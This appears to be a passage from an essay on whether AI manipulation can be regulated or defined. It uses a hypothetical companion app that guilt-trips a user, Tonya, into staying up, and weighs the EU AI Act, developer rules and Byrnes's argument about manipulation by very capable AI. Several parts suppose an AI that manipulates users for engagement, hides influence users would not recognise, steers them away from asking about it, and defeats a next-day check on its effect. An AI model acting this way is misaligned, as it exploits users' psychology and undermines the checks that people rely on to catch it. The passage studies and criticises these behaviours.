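The European Commission interprets the second condition as including unintended manipulation, because a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* adds that the ban also protects people who know about a technique but can't resist it, so the company couldn't defend the reproach by saying it was made openly. The Commission exempts manipulative behaviour that is merely incidental if the provider has taken suitable precautions, but the behaviour is hardly incidental when the reply was the one that won a test for keeping people online. The company also couldn't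 rely on the Act's exclusion for research if it ran the test on the public, because that exclusion doesn't extend to testing in real-world conditions.

The reproach probably fails the other two tests. Tonya knows what time it is and how tired she will be, so the reply probably doesn't appreciably impair her ability to decide, and twenty pleasant minutes are not a significant harm. The European Commission describes a much worse companion app that makes users emotionally dependent, encourages behaviour like addiction and may contribute to suicidal behaviour. If the reproach were likely to do this to some users, the company could be breaking the law even though Tonya was not significantly harmed. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Their size is one reason the Commission wants the prohibitions interpreted narrowly.

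The Act treats harm as objective in that none of the four conditions requires people to notice a harm or mind it. But it doesn't treat manipulation as harmful in itself. The European Commission says that the ban is partly meant to stop AI systems from reducing people to "mere tools for achieving certain ends". This Kantian complaint applies to how the company treats Tonya, but if she suffers no other harm, Article 5(1)(a) doesn't protect her.

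European consumer law might apply to an AI system that manipulates users into staying in an app. As the European Commission describes it, the law prohibits unfair practices that are likely to make consumers take transactional decisions they wouldn't otherwise have taken, and nobody has to prove that a consumer's behaviour changed. A court would have to decide whether staying in the app is a transactional decision.

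AI developers' own rules tend to forbid manipulative methods without requiring proof of harm. Anthropic's constitution describes how Claude should behave. *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, by the blogger thezvi, lists being non-manipulative among the parts of honesty that the constitution covers. Under the constitution, Claude should not exploit people's psychological weaknesses or bypass their rational agency, and should appeal to their emotions only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. By that standard, the reproach is wrong however much Tonya enjoys her evening, because she has no reason to feel guilty about going to bed. Under the constitution, Claude should also be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is engaging.

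Such a rule still leaves much to the model's judgment. Anthropic's *Claude new constitution* explains that the company wants its models to apply broad principles, and that it keeps "hard constraints" for some especially high-stakes behaviours. The rule against manipulation isn't a hard constraint.

OpenAI has a similar document, the Model Spec. Its 2025 versions forbid a model from steering users to pursue its own agenda, including by psychological manipulation. This rule doesn't fit the criticism very well, because it was the company that wanted longer conversations, and the model may have had no agenda. A section that OpenAI added in October 2025 fits better because it discourages language that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant.

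Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind consider both method and harm. They think manipulation always does "process harm", but they also look for "outcome harm", which occurs only if manipulation changes what someone believes or does in a way that is against her interests. Tonya seems no worse off if she ignores the reproach and goes to bed, but they also have a practical reason to examine the method, since developers can observe a model's behaviour before they release it. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which the company extended to manipulation in 2025, instead looks for manipulative capabilities that could lead to severe harm on a large scale.

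The AI Act's ban on manipulation requires actual or likely harm, while Anthropic and OpenAI restrict the method itself. A rule about the method is a more useful basis for reproach, because a regulator who has to show significant harm may not be able to act until some users are already unwell. But a developer's rules cover only its own models, and the developer usually decides whether it has followed them. A law that banned the method outright, with fines as large as those in the AI Act, would need a much clearer definition of manipulation than philosophers have given.

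### Whether a definition could restrain a very capable AI

Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, argues that probably no definition of manipulation is robust enough to build into a very capable AI. Steven Byrnes studies how to make AI safe if it works somewhat as human brains do, and he declines to say how far his argument applies to language models. It goes roughly as follows:

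1. People tend to think that someone is a victim of manipulation when her action traces back to another person's free will and not to her own. If Bob lies to her about what a button does and she presses it, Bob is the real source of the action.
2. This way of thinking treats free will as a starting point with no causes of its own. In reality, even people's deepest desires have causes, such as their biology and their surroundings.
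3. The better an AI can predict how people will respond to it, the less sense it makes to ask whether an action came from them or from the AI.
4. A very capable AI will eventually think in concepts that match the world closely. So a desire not to manipulate people, in the ordinary sense, may not restrain it.

If the companion app modeled Tonya well enough, it might predict that she would leave at 10:50 if it mentioned her early start, at 11:00 if it said goodnight, and at 11:20 if it reproached her. Any response, including silence, would then determine her bedtime, so the app couldn't simply leave the decision to her.

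Byrnes also thinks that people call influence "counsel" when they like it and "manipulation" when they don't. He points out that books have titles like *How to Win Friends and Influence People*, but not *How to Manipulate People into Liking You*. An AI with a strong goal of its own might likewise class every step as helpful advice while gradually shifting people's norms to suit its goal.

Byrnes considers several ways to draw the line and rejects them all. One, which Max Harms suggested in 2024 as a stopgap, compares what people value with what they would have valued if the AI had done nothing, and penalises the AI for any difference. Byrnes objected that even plain facts can change what people want. In the comments, Harms replied that he meant people's ultimate values, not their plans. The AI could tell him that a shop was closed, but it shouldn't tell him intense stories about the suffering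 of pigs that change how much he cares about the animals. Byrnes conceded that he might have overstated his objection, but said he still had no good idea how to give a brain-like AI such an abstract goal. Another weakness is that the proposal would permit the reproach on any single night, because the reproach changes Tonya's plans for the evening and not what she ultimately cares about.

Another standard is the conclusion Tonya would reach if she could reflect for as long as she liked in good conditions. The AI would be advising her if it moved her towards that conclusion and manipulating her if it moved her away. Byrnes thinks this is worth considering, but he isn't sure that such reflection has a definite result, since someone who reflected forever might go mad. He also doesn't know how to train an AI to care about this standard.

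One commenter thought it would be better to ask what people consider a legitimate way to change their minds. Many people refuse heroin even though they know they would enjoy it and want more, because they don't trust the opinion they would have afterwards. Byrnes agreed that "legitimate" was a helpful word, but didn't think it gave him the exact definition he was looking for.

Another commenter described, with some uncertainty, an idea from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group. Before acting, the AI would consider all the people Tonya might become depending on what it did, and would act only if they approved on the whole. After a year of reproaches, Tonya might approve of them. But the versions of her who had received plain goodnights probably wouldn't, and there could be more of those versions. This way, the AI doesn't ask only the Tonya it has already changed, though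 the answer depends on how it weighs the different versions.

Byrnes is more sympathetic to an AI that gives people information but is indifferent to what they end up wanting. This is almost the opposite of manipulation as Klenk defines it, which involves indifference to whether people see good reasons. Such an app would never reproach Tonya to keep her talking. But Byrnes thinks the most important use of very capable AI will be to discover surprising truths and explain them to people, and he doubts that anyone can explain something new and difficult without caring whether the listener understands it. Since beliefs and desires are entangled, an AI that tries to change what people believe will also influence what they want.

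A commenter answered that the AI could aim to make people understand the evidence and arguments without aiming at a particular conclusion. This seems the most promising reply, because good doctors already do something similar. They may work hard to make a patient understand the risks of an operation and still leave the decision to him. But this wouldn't solve the whole problem, since someone has to choose which arguments to explain, and a clever enough adviser could influence the patient just by selecting them.

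Other commenters thought people could manage without an exact definition of manipulation by instructing an obedient AI not to influence them in ways they would call manipulation, and to tell them about doubtful cases. Someone objected that an AI with even a slight preference for a world full of pink ponies might look for kinds of influence that its user wouldn't recognise as manipulation, or might steer her away from asking about them. She might be satisfied at every step and still end up with many ponies that she would never have agreed to at the start.

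One commenter gave a reason to think an exact definition of manipulation exists. An intelligent system that divides a large problem among its parts has to stop each part from taking over the others, so it needs something like a rule against manipulation. Byrnes replied that human minds don't consist of such separate parts. Even if the commenter is right, nobody has yet worked out what the rule is.

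People can judge the goodnight reply without an exact definition, just as they can recognise a guilt trip from a friend. The lack of a definition matters more when a system searches for ways around a rule, as the company's automatic test already does in a crude way. If the company bans reproaches, the test may select promises of one more thing to say, and if it bans those too, stories that reach their best part at eleven. The company would do better to stop choosing replies by how long they keep people talking, and to ask users the next day whether they got to bed when they meant to. But a much more capable system could also defeat that check by convincing Tonya that she had meant to stay up.
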